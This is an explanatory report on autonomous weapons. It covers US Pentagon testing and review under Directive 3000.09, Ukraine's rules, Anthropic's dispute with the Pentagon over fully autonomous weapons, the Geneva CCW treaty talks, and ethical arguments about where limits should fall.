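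The GAO published its assessment on 30 June 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office stopped overseeing 90 of its 173 programmes. Some had been cancelled or merged, so the lack of staff doesn't explain the whole drop. But the remaining officers told the GAO that they each had more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The office also lost expertise in electronic warfare, which is a particular problem for judging drones because jamming causes so many of their failures.

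Oversight is also weak for fast-track programmes, and new autonomous weapons are natural candidates for a fast track. The office received $10.6 million in 2024 to extend its oversight to these programmes, but few were on its list in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The cuts may do less harm than their size suggests, because the services still test their own weapons. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) said that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. But a second opinion is most useful when the service has already decided that it wants the weapon.

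The public has also lost easy access to the results. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. POGO argues that the removal appears to break the law, which requires an unclassified annual report to be published online. In mid-August the files were still on the site for anyone who knew their addresses, and POGO has posted copies.

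### Whether combat is the best test

Many developers argue that no test range can reproduce the jamming, mud, operator fatigue and enemy resistance found at the front. Most European airspace is also closed to this kind of testing. "Nothing [that arrives on the frontlines] works," Alex Kinash of the drone company Vermeer said at a conference, according to Resilience Media, because conditions change so fast that soldiers and engineers have to adapt each product there. Helsing's HF-1 seems to have improved through such adaptation. The German company Quantum Systems likewise fixed early faults in its Vector reconnaissance drone and became one of the more successful foreign suppliers in Ukraine.

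Even the Pentagon's test office sometimes accepts combat results. The US Air Force dropped 14 of its GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the office found the bombs guided accurately and functioned as intended, and that it ended its oversight of the bomb. By the trial-size formula, 14 successes in 14 support a reliability of about 81 percent. The decision was still reasonable because the bomb, unlike a small drone that searches for trucks, already had a long test record and flew to fixed points that people had chosen.

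Combat is a good test of mission reliability if someone counts every launch. But units log hits more carefully than losses, commanders choose which drones to send against which targets, and failed drones usually land where nobody can reach them. Ten thousand poorly recorded combat launches may therefore provide less evidence of reliability than 59 well-recorded launches on a test range.

Ukrainian soldiers told Resilience Media that people can die if a new weapon works less well than the one it replaces. The investor Nicholas Nelson accepts that start-ups need ambition but calls "fake it till you make it" dangerous in defence. The companies argue that failure is part of development, which is reasonable for prototypes. The argument is less convincing when the same company sells the product as proven in battle, because it is then citing its successes as evidence that the product works while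 discounting its failures as experiments.

Combat is a poor test for wrong-target errors because the victims would be civilians, wounded soldiers or prisoners, and the errors may never be discovered. Carrying out 299 live attacks near civilians to find out whether the error rate is below 1 percent would be indefensible.

A safer way to test at the front is to let the software choose targets without acting on its choices. A person flies or confirms each attack as usual, the drone records what it would have attacked, and analysts compare the two. If one in ten of the 10,000 or so Hornets that Ukraine used in three months had sent back a usable record, its army would have had about 1,000 comparisons, over three times as many as it would need to support a claim of 99 percent reliability. The operator would sometimes be wrong too, so analysts would have to examine each disagreement. The records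 would also come from places where pilots already expected to find the enemy, so a weapon that passed there would still need testing on roads full of civilian traffic.

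## National rules and company limits

Test results protect people only if someone can use them to keep a weapon out of service. In the United States, a few senior officials have that power over most autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that also supplies the best-known definitions, sets out the procedure they follow.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and Horowitz notes that it doesn't require a human in the loop either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy prohibits neither developing nor using such weapons, contrary to "a number of news reports." According to War on the Rocks, many people inside the Pentagon also thought the directive banned them before the 2023 revision.

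The directive requires human judgement, but people can exercise it well before an attack. The Congressional Research Service describes this judgement as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander might study a road, find only military traffic on it, and send a drone to attack any truck there during the next 20 minutes. That could be enough judgement, even though nobody approves the individual truck.

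### Which weapons need senior review

The directive's categories would apply to the machines in this war roughly as follows.

| Machine | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact | No | The directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides manually |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | No | Semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target |
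| The same drone with an extra mode for picking its own target | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Supervised interceptors protecting a staffed base from a mass drone raid | No | Exempt as local defence against materiel targets |
| Supervised interceptors protecting a column of ground robots | No | Exempt as defence of uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets |
| Drone that finds and jams enemy radios by itself | No | Exempt if the force is non-lethal, non-kinetic and aimed at materiel |
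| Drone that attacks any truck it finds on a road | Yes | Autonomous, and no exemption applies |

The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons and exempt autonomous weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review. A drone with terminal guidance therefore needs evidence that it works, but not approval from senior Pentagon officials.

The exemptions for supervised weapons rely heavily on the human operator. The Department of Defense defines these weapons as ones whose operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably have qualified for an exemption, since they defended against missiles and had crews watching the screens.

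Commanders need the senior approvals before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. This matters because Ukrainian companies already sell target recognition as a separate module. An American unit that added one to a terminal-guidance drone and let the drone choose targets would have a new autonomous weapon, even if the airframe and warhead stayed the same.

### Two rounds of approval

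A weapon that needs senior review goes through it twice. All three officials in each column must approve.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
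| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations of the controls, training and tactics confirm that they can |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests have assessed reliability under those conditions |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in conditions and use |
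| Software | The AI plans fit the Pentagon's ethical principles | The developer has shown that it can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

Formal development begins only after an early design stage, so a company may already have a prototype by the first review. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. American forces can therefore try out a weapon that picks its own targets before anyone approves it for combat. This seems sensible because the second review needs test results.

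The directive sets no minimum reliability. Testing must meet a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and the officials decide what that means. If a truck-hunting drone made 59 attacks in trials without hitting a wrong target, that would support a claim that fewer than 5 percent of its attacks hit a wrong target. The officials could approve the drone for an empty desert road and reject it for a village, and both decisions would comply with the directive. A single threshold would suit such different settings badly, but without one, outsiders can't easily tell a strict review from a lenient one.

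The rules on time and place are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or stop until it gets more input from the operator. A drone with a jammed link can't get that input, so it has to stop. The truck hunter would need to break off when its 20 minutes ran out or when it drifted away from the road, and its navigation would have to be accurate enough to detect the drift.

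This procedure is hard to apply to software that is updated often. Developers must show that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly, but each correction needs testing. An update also needs a new senior review if it changes the algorithms, targets, setting or expected countermeasures so much that the original approval no longer covers it. A developer that releases a version every two weeks would produce 26 a year, far more than three busy senior Pentagon officials could review. The number that needed a new review would depend largely on how broadly the officials worded the first approval.

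### Waivers and secrecy

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this a significant loophole. The separate requirements for testing and legal review aren't mentioned in the waiver provision, so they should still apply. But under a waiver, senior officials don't have to check the test results before troops receive the weapon.

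Little is public about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed such a weapon, or developers had kept designs within the exemptions to avoid the extra work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

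Congress has since demanded more information. The Congressional Research Service lists three requirements from successive annual defence acts:

- The 2024 act requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.
- The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
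- The 2026 act requires notice of any waiver.

These laws let Congress find out about a weak review, but they don't set a standard for a good one.

### A revision that is overdue

In June 2026, President Donald Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to US policy, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it.

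The memorandum also requires a review every year. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, describes the 2023 version as the first major update since 2012. Yearly revision would suit such a fast-changing technology, but developers might have to design a weapon under one version of the directive and get it approved under another.

Opponents of a quick rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy worry mainly about testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was also concerned about harm to American and allied troops. That concern is realistic, since troops are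 often the people nearest to a malfunctioning weapon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the existing procedure into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, completed on 10 June. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

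Some of these requirements fit small drones poorly. After a jammer cuts the link, nobody can supervise or stop a drone that hunts trucks autonomously. If the draft covers semi-autonomous weapons, the same problem arises with a terminal-guidance drone in its final dive. A lenient reading would allow a stop command that works only while the link is up, but a strict one would prohibit attacks after the link is lost, which is the use armies most want the software for. Keeping records is also difficult, because a drone that explodes destroys any records it hasn't already transmitted.

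The draft would have the Pentagon's independent test office check that weapons work against adaptive opponents, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The provisions were still a committee draft in June, and Congress could change or drop them before passing the act.

The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use more of these machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new drone command to begin operating. According to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs. He has also issued guidance to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues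 ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Both steps increase the pressure on the people who have to apply the directive, though they don't change what it requires.

### Ukraine's bar on fully autonomous attacks

Ukraine's rule is stricter than the American one but much less clearly documented. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. It also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ban is an internal instruction, which the ministry could presumably change without public debate.

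Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on using AI during the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would forbid terminal guidance, which the ministry tests in public and wants on every frontline drone. UNITED24 Media's version is therefore more plausible, but it still has to be read loosely, because a pilot who marks a truck and then loses the video has verified the target once but can't check it again before impact. A drone that picks its own target would break the rule under either version.

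Danylo Tsvok heads the ministry's Defence AI Centre, which opened in March 2026. *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, by Gatopoulos and Arhirova, quotes him in April as saying, "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield." He also said that the future belongs to autonomous systems and that AI can automate parts of the kill chain. These statements are compatible, but they do not specify which parts a person should keep if efficiency is the criterion.

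Tsvok was more open about the difficulty in a later interview. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder) reports that Ukraine's principle is to keep a human in the loop, but that Tsvok thinks AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. He asked how people would keep up with the decisions that autonomous systems propose, but did not suggest removing people from the loop.

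The rule also seems to conflict with the tests in Crimea that Fedorov described. The ministry may regard them as separate from normal use, and the Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction between experiments and operational use. But an attack on real enemy targets in occupied territory looks much more like operational use.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. The experiments on over-trust support part of this, but the rule can still help, because a pilot who sees a bus through a working camera can decline to mark it as a target.

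If Ukraine relaxes the rule, it will most likely start with interceptors. Tsvok expects wider use of autonomous interceptors soon, according to Gatopoulos and Arhirova. Interceptors target drones with nobody on board and often have only seconds to act. The American directive already exempts many supervised interceptors from senior review, so Ukraine could loosen its rule somewhat for interceptors and still have one at least as strict as the American one.

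### Britain, Israel, Russia and China

An older Congressional Research Service brief, *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, appears to list Britain, Israel and Russia among the opponents of a pre-emptive ban and to put China in a category of its own. These positions are only a rough guide to national rules, because a government can oppose a treaty and still restrict its own forces.

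*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British defence ministry's policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon or by setting its limits beforehand. A drone with terminal guidance should easily meet the requirement, because a person marks the target. A weapon that hunts for trucks might also meet it if its commander restricted it to a suitable road for a short time. This makes the British policy close to the American one in effect.

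Israel's delegates to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have also used the American wording of appropriate human judgement. It would allow terminal guidance and could allow some weapons that pick their own targets. It doesn't specify who in the Israeli forces must approve such a weapon, or on what evidence.

Russian delegates accept that people should keep control of weapons but argue that each state should decide what form that control takes. Russia could then argue that programming a drone before launch is enough control, even for a drone like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, which apparently had no antenna through which anyone could have stopped it.

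China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it was concerned with weapons that meet all of several criteria, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn by themselves. Few real weapons would meet them all. The description would exclude a weapon that hunts trucks using fixed software and has a working stop command, as well as a drone with terminal guidance. This is a diplomatic position, however, and the Chinese armed forces may follow stricter or looser rules internally.

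### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict how an army uses its product. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked about the Pentagon's use of the model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to limit that use.

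Hegseth had already moved to prevent such limits. On 9 January he ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policy for the Pentagon but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. Anthropic's objection is narrower than that of campaigners who want a permanent ban, because better models could resolve it. Models have improved a good deal since Amodei's statement, but a developer would still have to test the whole weapon, since a model that reasons well can fail on a blurred thermal image.

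The Pentagon argues that the government should decide how to use a lawful tool, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Officers also need to know that a system they have planned around will still work during an operation. Trump's June memorandum addresses this concern. According to Small Wars Journal, it calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy.

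This is a good argument against letting a supplier switch off a system mid-battle, but a less convincing one for making a supplier approve a use it considers unsafe. A company that makes helicopter rotors can refuse to certify them above a certain load without claiming a right to direct the war. A use can also be lawful but unreliable. The law of war forbids attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it sets no maximum error rate, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the reliability of the AI models the Pentagon uses. The remaining check on reliability is the directive's review, which the deputy secretary can waive.

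OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful uses but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive requires human judgement but not a human in the loop, so that clause probably restricts the Pentagon much less than Anthropic's refusal would have. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, so a drone that has lost its link could not use them.

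On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, with up to six months to move to other products. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay. According to the Congressional Research Service, that undid the injunction. As of late April 2026, the Pentagon was in the stronger legal position, but the courts had not finally decided whether its measures were legal.

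The dispute has had little direct effect on armed drones so far. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's limit would not have applied to a drone with terminal guidance, because a person selects the target. It would have kept Claude from choosing targets for a drone that hunts trucks, but the developer could have used a small open-source network such as YOLOv8 instead, without asking its makers for approval.

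## The treaty talks and the arguments about where the line should sit

A treaty could hold opposing armies to the same rule, whereas a national directive binds only one country's forces and a supplier's refusal binds only its customers. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict weapons including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

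### The experts' draft

In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate, quoted in CCW (2025), left open what kind of instrument it would be, so states that want a treaty and states that don't could work on the same text.

The draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Setting the type of target beforehand didn't count as intervening, so the definition included a drone told to attack any T-72. These were its main terms:

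- a ban on weapons that nobody can use in line with the law of war, and on any use whose effects the attacker can't anticipate and limit as that law requires
- "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on the types of target, area, duration and number of attacks
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or deactivate itself
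- legal reviews, testing, training and measures against over-trust

The draft's bans mostly restated existing law, which already prohibits weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its limits on area, time and targets were more practical, but it specified only that states "should" apply them. The draft was also more lenient about jammed drones than the US Senate committee's bill, if that bill is read strictly, because a drone that had lost its link could comply with the draft by shutting itself down after a set time.

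### The final week, 31 August to 4 September 2026

On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, cut a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. In the UN transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut. The chair later stopped the clock, so the date was officially still 4 September when the group adopted its report by consensus.

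*UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It kept a definition, a requirement for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the law of war. The chair said it also still requires that people can understand a weapon's likely effects. That requirement is useful, but it doesn't ensure reliability, because an army can understand that its drone is unreliable.

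According to an automatic UN transcript of 4 September, the chair said the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on what its makers designed it for, which makes it stricter in one respect than it first appears. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have chosen and a class of targets within which the machine chooses, much as the American directive does.

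States agreed on the wording but not on what it requires. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, reflects this in its subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?" Türkiye, for example, stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant human control in every phase of use.

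Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It would legally require a person to understand the weapon and the situation well enough to make a real decision, and to be able to act on it. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the text to ensure that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and wanted the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". American and Turkish delegates later spoke of "control and human judgment". Read narrowly, that phrase could allow software limits to supply the control.

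### What happened in November

The experts recommended that the convention's review conference endorse their text and decide by consensus what to do next. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records what delegates said they wanted at a preparatory meeting a week later. Austria and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate. India wanted more deliberation, and the United States suggested several more years of work with legal and technical subgroups. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Panama proposed that the group meet for at most five days a year if it was only going to repeat itself.

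Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign, counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its members. The campaign's count of states in favour of a binding instrument reached 98 during the November conference (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier two, because a state can favour a treaty in principle without being ready to negotiate on this text.

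Because the conference decides by consensus, the support of 98 states was not enough to open negotiations on a protocol. On 20 November it instead extended the experts' drafting work to 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). It left the experts to recommend whether the text should be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, accurately describes this as a minimal result.

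The General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has been much more favourable, but its resolutions aren't binding. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on these weapons and four voted against, including Russia and India. A second resolution passed in 2024 by 166 votes to three, with Ukraine and Poland among those that abstained. The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called on the convention's parties to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". In committee, 156 states voted for it and five voted against, including Russia and the United States. The United States had supported the two earlier resolutions.

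Supporters of a treaty could bypass the deadlock. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of its parties call a conference on a new protocol, but adopting one without consensus would still be difficult. States could also negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably bind mainly states that don't make them.

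### Five places for the line

None of the main proposals for new rules would cover terminal guidance, because a person picks the target. The proposals differ on how to treat weapons that select their own targets.

| Where the line sits | Interceptor that picks which drones to hit | Drone that attacks any tank in an area | Drone that attacks soldiers it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At choosing individual targets | Banned, unless exempt | Banned | Banned |
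| At attacking people | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| At unpredictable systems | Probably allowed | Depends on tests | Very hard to justify |
| At limits of area, time and type of target | Allowed within the limits | Allowed within the limits | Depends on whether people are a permitted type |
| Nowhere beyond existing law | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack |

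**Choosing individual targets.** Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012, and early campaigners drew the line at weapons that choose their own targets. The best argument for this line is its simplicity, since a person either looked at the target and chose it or didn't. The line also matches the evidence, because software is much better at following a marked truck than at deciding which truck to attack. But without an exemption, a ban drawn here would outlaw the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun. Stop Killer Robots now asks for a narrower ban, covering weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, with rules for the rest.

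**Attacking people.** The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and restricting all others. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The people at risk include civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and criminals.

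The technical evidence supports this line better than any other, because nobody has published a test in which software reliably distinguished a fighter from a civilian, or a soldier taking aim from one surrendering. The ban would, oddly, protect a soldier walking beside a tank but not the three soldiers inside it. But the ICRC's reasoning is mostly about mistakes, and a tank is much harder than a man in a field to mistake for something civilian.

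The law of war already obliges attackers to limit an attack's effects, which they can't do if they can't predict what the weapon will do. Few governments openly dispute this, but governments haven't agreed on how much predictability is enough. The law professor Rain Liivoja notes, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that the Geneva group repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" and failed to agree on it.

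Part of the difficulty is that "predictable" can mean either that a weapon's error rate is known or that the outcome of each attack is known. If tests show that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle in one attack out of 100, its error rate is predictable, although nobody can tell which attack will go wrong. A commander can weigh a known rate against the number of civilians nearby. A drone that has made no errors in 20 attacks, all on one range, has a less predictable error rate despite its better record.

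**Limits on area, time and type of target** are the second part of the ICRC's proposal, and many states that dislike bans can accept some version of them. They reduce harm even if the software doesn't improve. Suppose 30 civilian vehicles an hour use a road, and a drone wrongly attacks one in every 2,000 it sees. If it hunts for 20 minutes, it sees about ten, and the chance of a wrong attack is 0.5 percent. A series of such drones hunting around the clock would see 720 a day, and the chance of at least one wrong attack that day would be about 30 percent.

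The ICRC would also restrict targets to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes. The rule would allow a drone to hunt T-72s but not civilian trucks that an army has borrowed, and it would clearly exclude petrol stations. This would limit an army's use of these weapons against enemy supplies, since a good part of any supply effort can travel in ordinary trucks.

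Russia holds that current law fully applies to autonomous weapons and expects the weapons to reduce harm. Türkiye opposes a binding instrument too, and India warns against stigmatising the technology. The strongest argument for relying on existing law is that it forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, while a treaty written around the software of 2026 could prohibit a safer weapon in 2035. That is a serious objection to detailed technical rules. But autonomous weapons raise the questions of what error rate is acceptable and how much testing is enough, and existing law doesn't settle either.

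### A country under attack

India also told the preparatory meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, made the same argument more bluntly in 2024, when he said the country needed "maximum automation". An army that is short of soldiers, and whose opponent already uses weapons that pick their own targets, could lose lives and territory if it obeys a limit that its opponent ignores. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, applied the same reasoning when they left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

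The argument is strongest against a ban on all machine target selection, because that would cover the interceptors that defend cities, and weaker against a ban on letting machines select people as targets. Most of the measured benefit of AI in this war comes from navigation and terminal guidance, which the narrower ban would still allow, and no published data shows a military gain from letting drones choose which people to kill. Refusing that capability probably puts Ukraine at little disadvantage today. The disadvantage could grow if the software improves, or if jamming becomes so heavy that pilots can rarely fly a drone close enough to mark a person as a target.

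### Objections that better machines wouldn't answer

If fair tests showed that a drone attacked the wrong object only once in a million encounters, people who object only to mistakes would have little reason to object, but two other objections would remain.

Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, made the argument from human dignity in a 2013 report. He argued that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people, because a decision to kill someone requires a person who can weigh that life and choose to spare it. A common reply is that artillery often kills people whom no gunner has seen, and that a pilot watching doesn't make being hit by an FPV drone any more dignified. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that killing in war today is personal. But the officer who ordered the shelling chose the place and time, and could have held fire on learning that a family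 was sheltering there. Hit rates can't settle whether that difference matters morally. If it does, it favours drawing the line at attacks on people, because concern for human dignity doesn't apply to equipment such as radars.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the second objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if a machine chooses the victim, it may be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander, and it is pointless to punish the machine. Under the December draft, responsibility always stays with people and states. That principle is easier to apply to a commander who sends a drone with a known 5 percent wrong-target rate down a busy road than to one whose software fails in a way nobody foresaw, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. In the second case, a commander who acted in good faith might not be guilty of any crime, although the state could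 still owe reparations.

Better records would close part of this gap. If investigators can establish which version flew, what its tests showed and what the commander knew about the road, they can often find someone who was careless. Unfortunately, "traceability" was among the words the negotiators cut.

### Machines compared with frightened soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument in favour of these weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a soldier who is unsure whether someone is armed may shoot first to stay alive, while a robot can let the other person shoot first and doesn't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cited a US Army survey in Iraq in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

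Human control can go badly wrong. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians in and around Kherson. The operators had working video and knew what they were attacking. Autonomous software wouldn't have prevented these attacks, because the people who give such orders would also choose the software's targets.

Testing Arkin's claim would require the wrong-target rates of people and machines in the same kind of situation, which no army publishes. Suppose pilots attack the wrong target in 1 percent of attacks and the software does so in 0.5 percent. Researchers would need about 4,700 attacks by each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95 percent confidence. Ukraine flies enough FPV missions to provide the pilots' data in a few days, if someone recorded what each drone hit. The software's data could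 come from having it log the targets it would choose without attacking them.

The machine also has to be compared with the human it would replace. A drone pilot in a dugout several kilometres away has less reason to panic than an infantryman at a doorway, and can often fly round for another look. Total harm could rise even if the machine has a lower error rate. If people make 1,000 attacks with a 1 percent error rate, they hit 10 wrong targets. If cheap autonomy lets the same army make 3,000 attacks with half that error rate, it hits 15.

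### The case against generative AI

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that governments should bar generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, from controlling or guiding weapons. These models sometimes present false output as certain, and nobody can reliably predict when they will. In an office, someone may catch the mistake later, but a weapon that acts on it could kill civilians or friendly troops.

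Her proposal would affect few drones in use today, because the small detectors they carry aren't generative. This is partly a strength, since states can ban a technology more easily before their armies depend on it, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995.

The models keep improving, which weakens any argument based on how often they erred in 2025, but a weapon that used one would still need its own trials. Cummings therefore makes a strong case for keeping these models out of weapons until such trials exist, but a weaker case for a permanent ban.

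A harder objection to her position is that ordinary detectors also make confident mistakes, such as labelling a puddle as a vehicle. If the concern is civilian deaths, a rule should limit the tested error rate, not the type of model. Otherwise an army could comply by replacing a good generative model with a worse detector. But a narrow detector has a short list of possible outputs, so testers can check each one, whereas a model that interprets free-text orders can go wrong in far more ways. It may be reasonable to require much more evidence for generative models without banning them.

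A ban on "any form" of weapon control by language models would have to specify what counts as control. A model might plan the route, suggest targets to an officer or describe what a camera sees, while older software steers. If an officer approves each suggestion, the model isn't formally in control, but people who trust a machine that is usually right tend to approve its mistakes too.

### Verification when the difference is software

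Arms control traditionally counts things that are hard to hide, such as missile silos and bombers. But a semi-autonomous drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, camera, computer and warhead. The semi-autonomous drone waits for the pilot to mark one of the trucks its detector has found, while the autonomous one marks the highest-scoring truck by itself. Converting the first into the second could take only a small software update, which a crew could install in a dugout.

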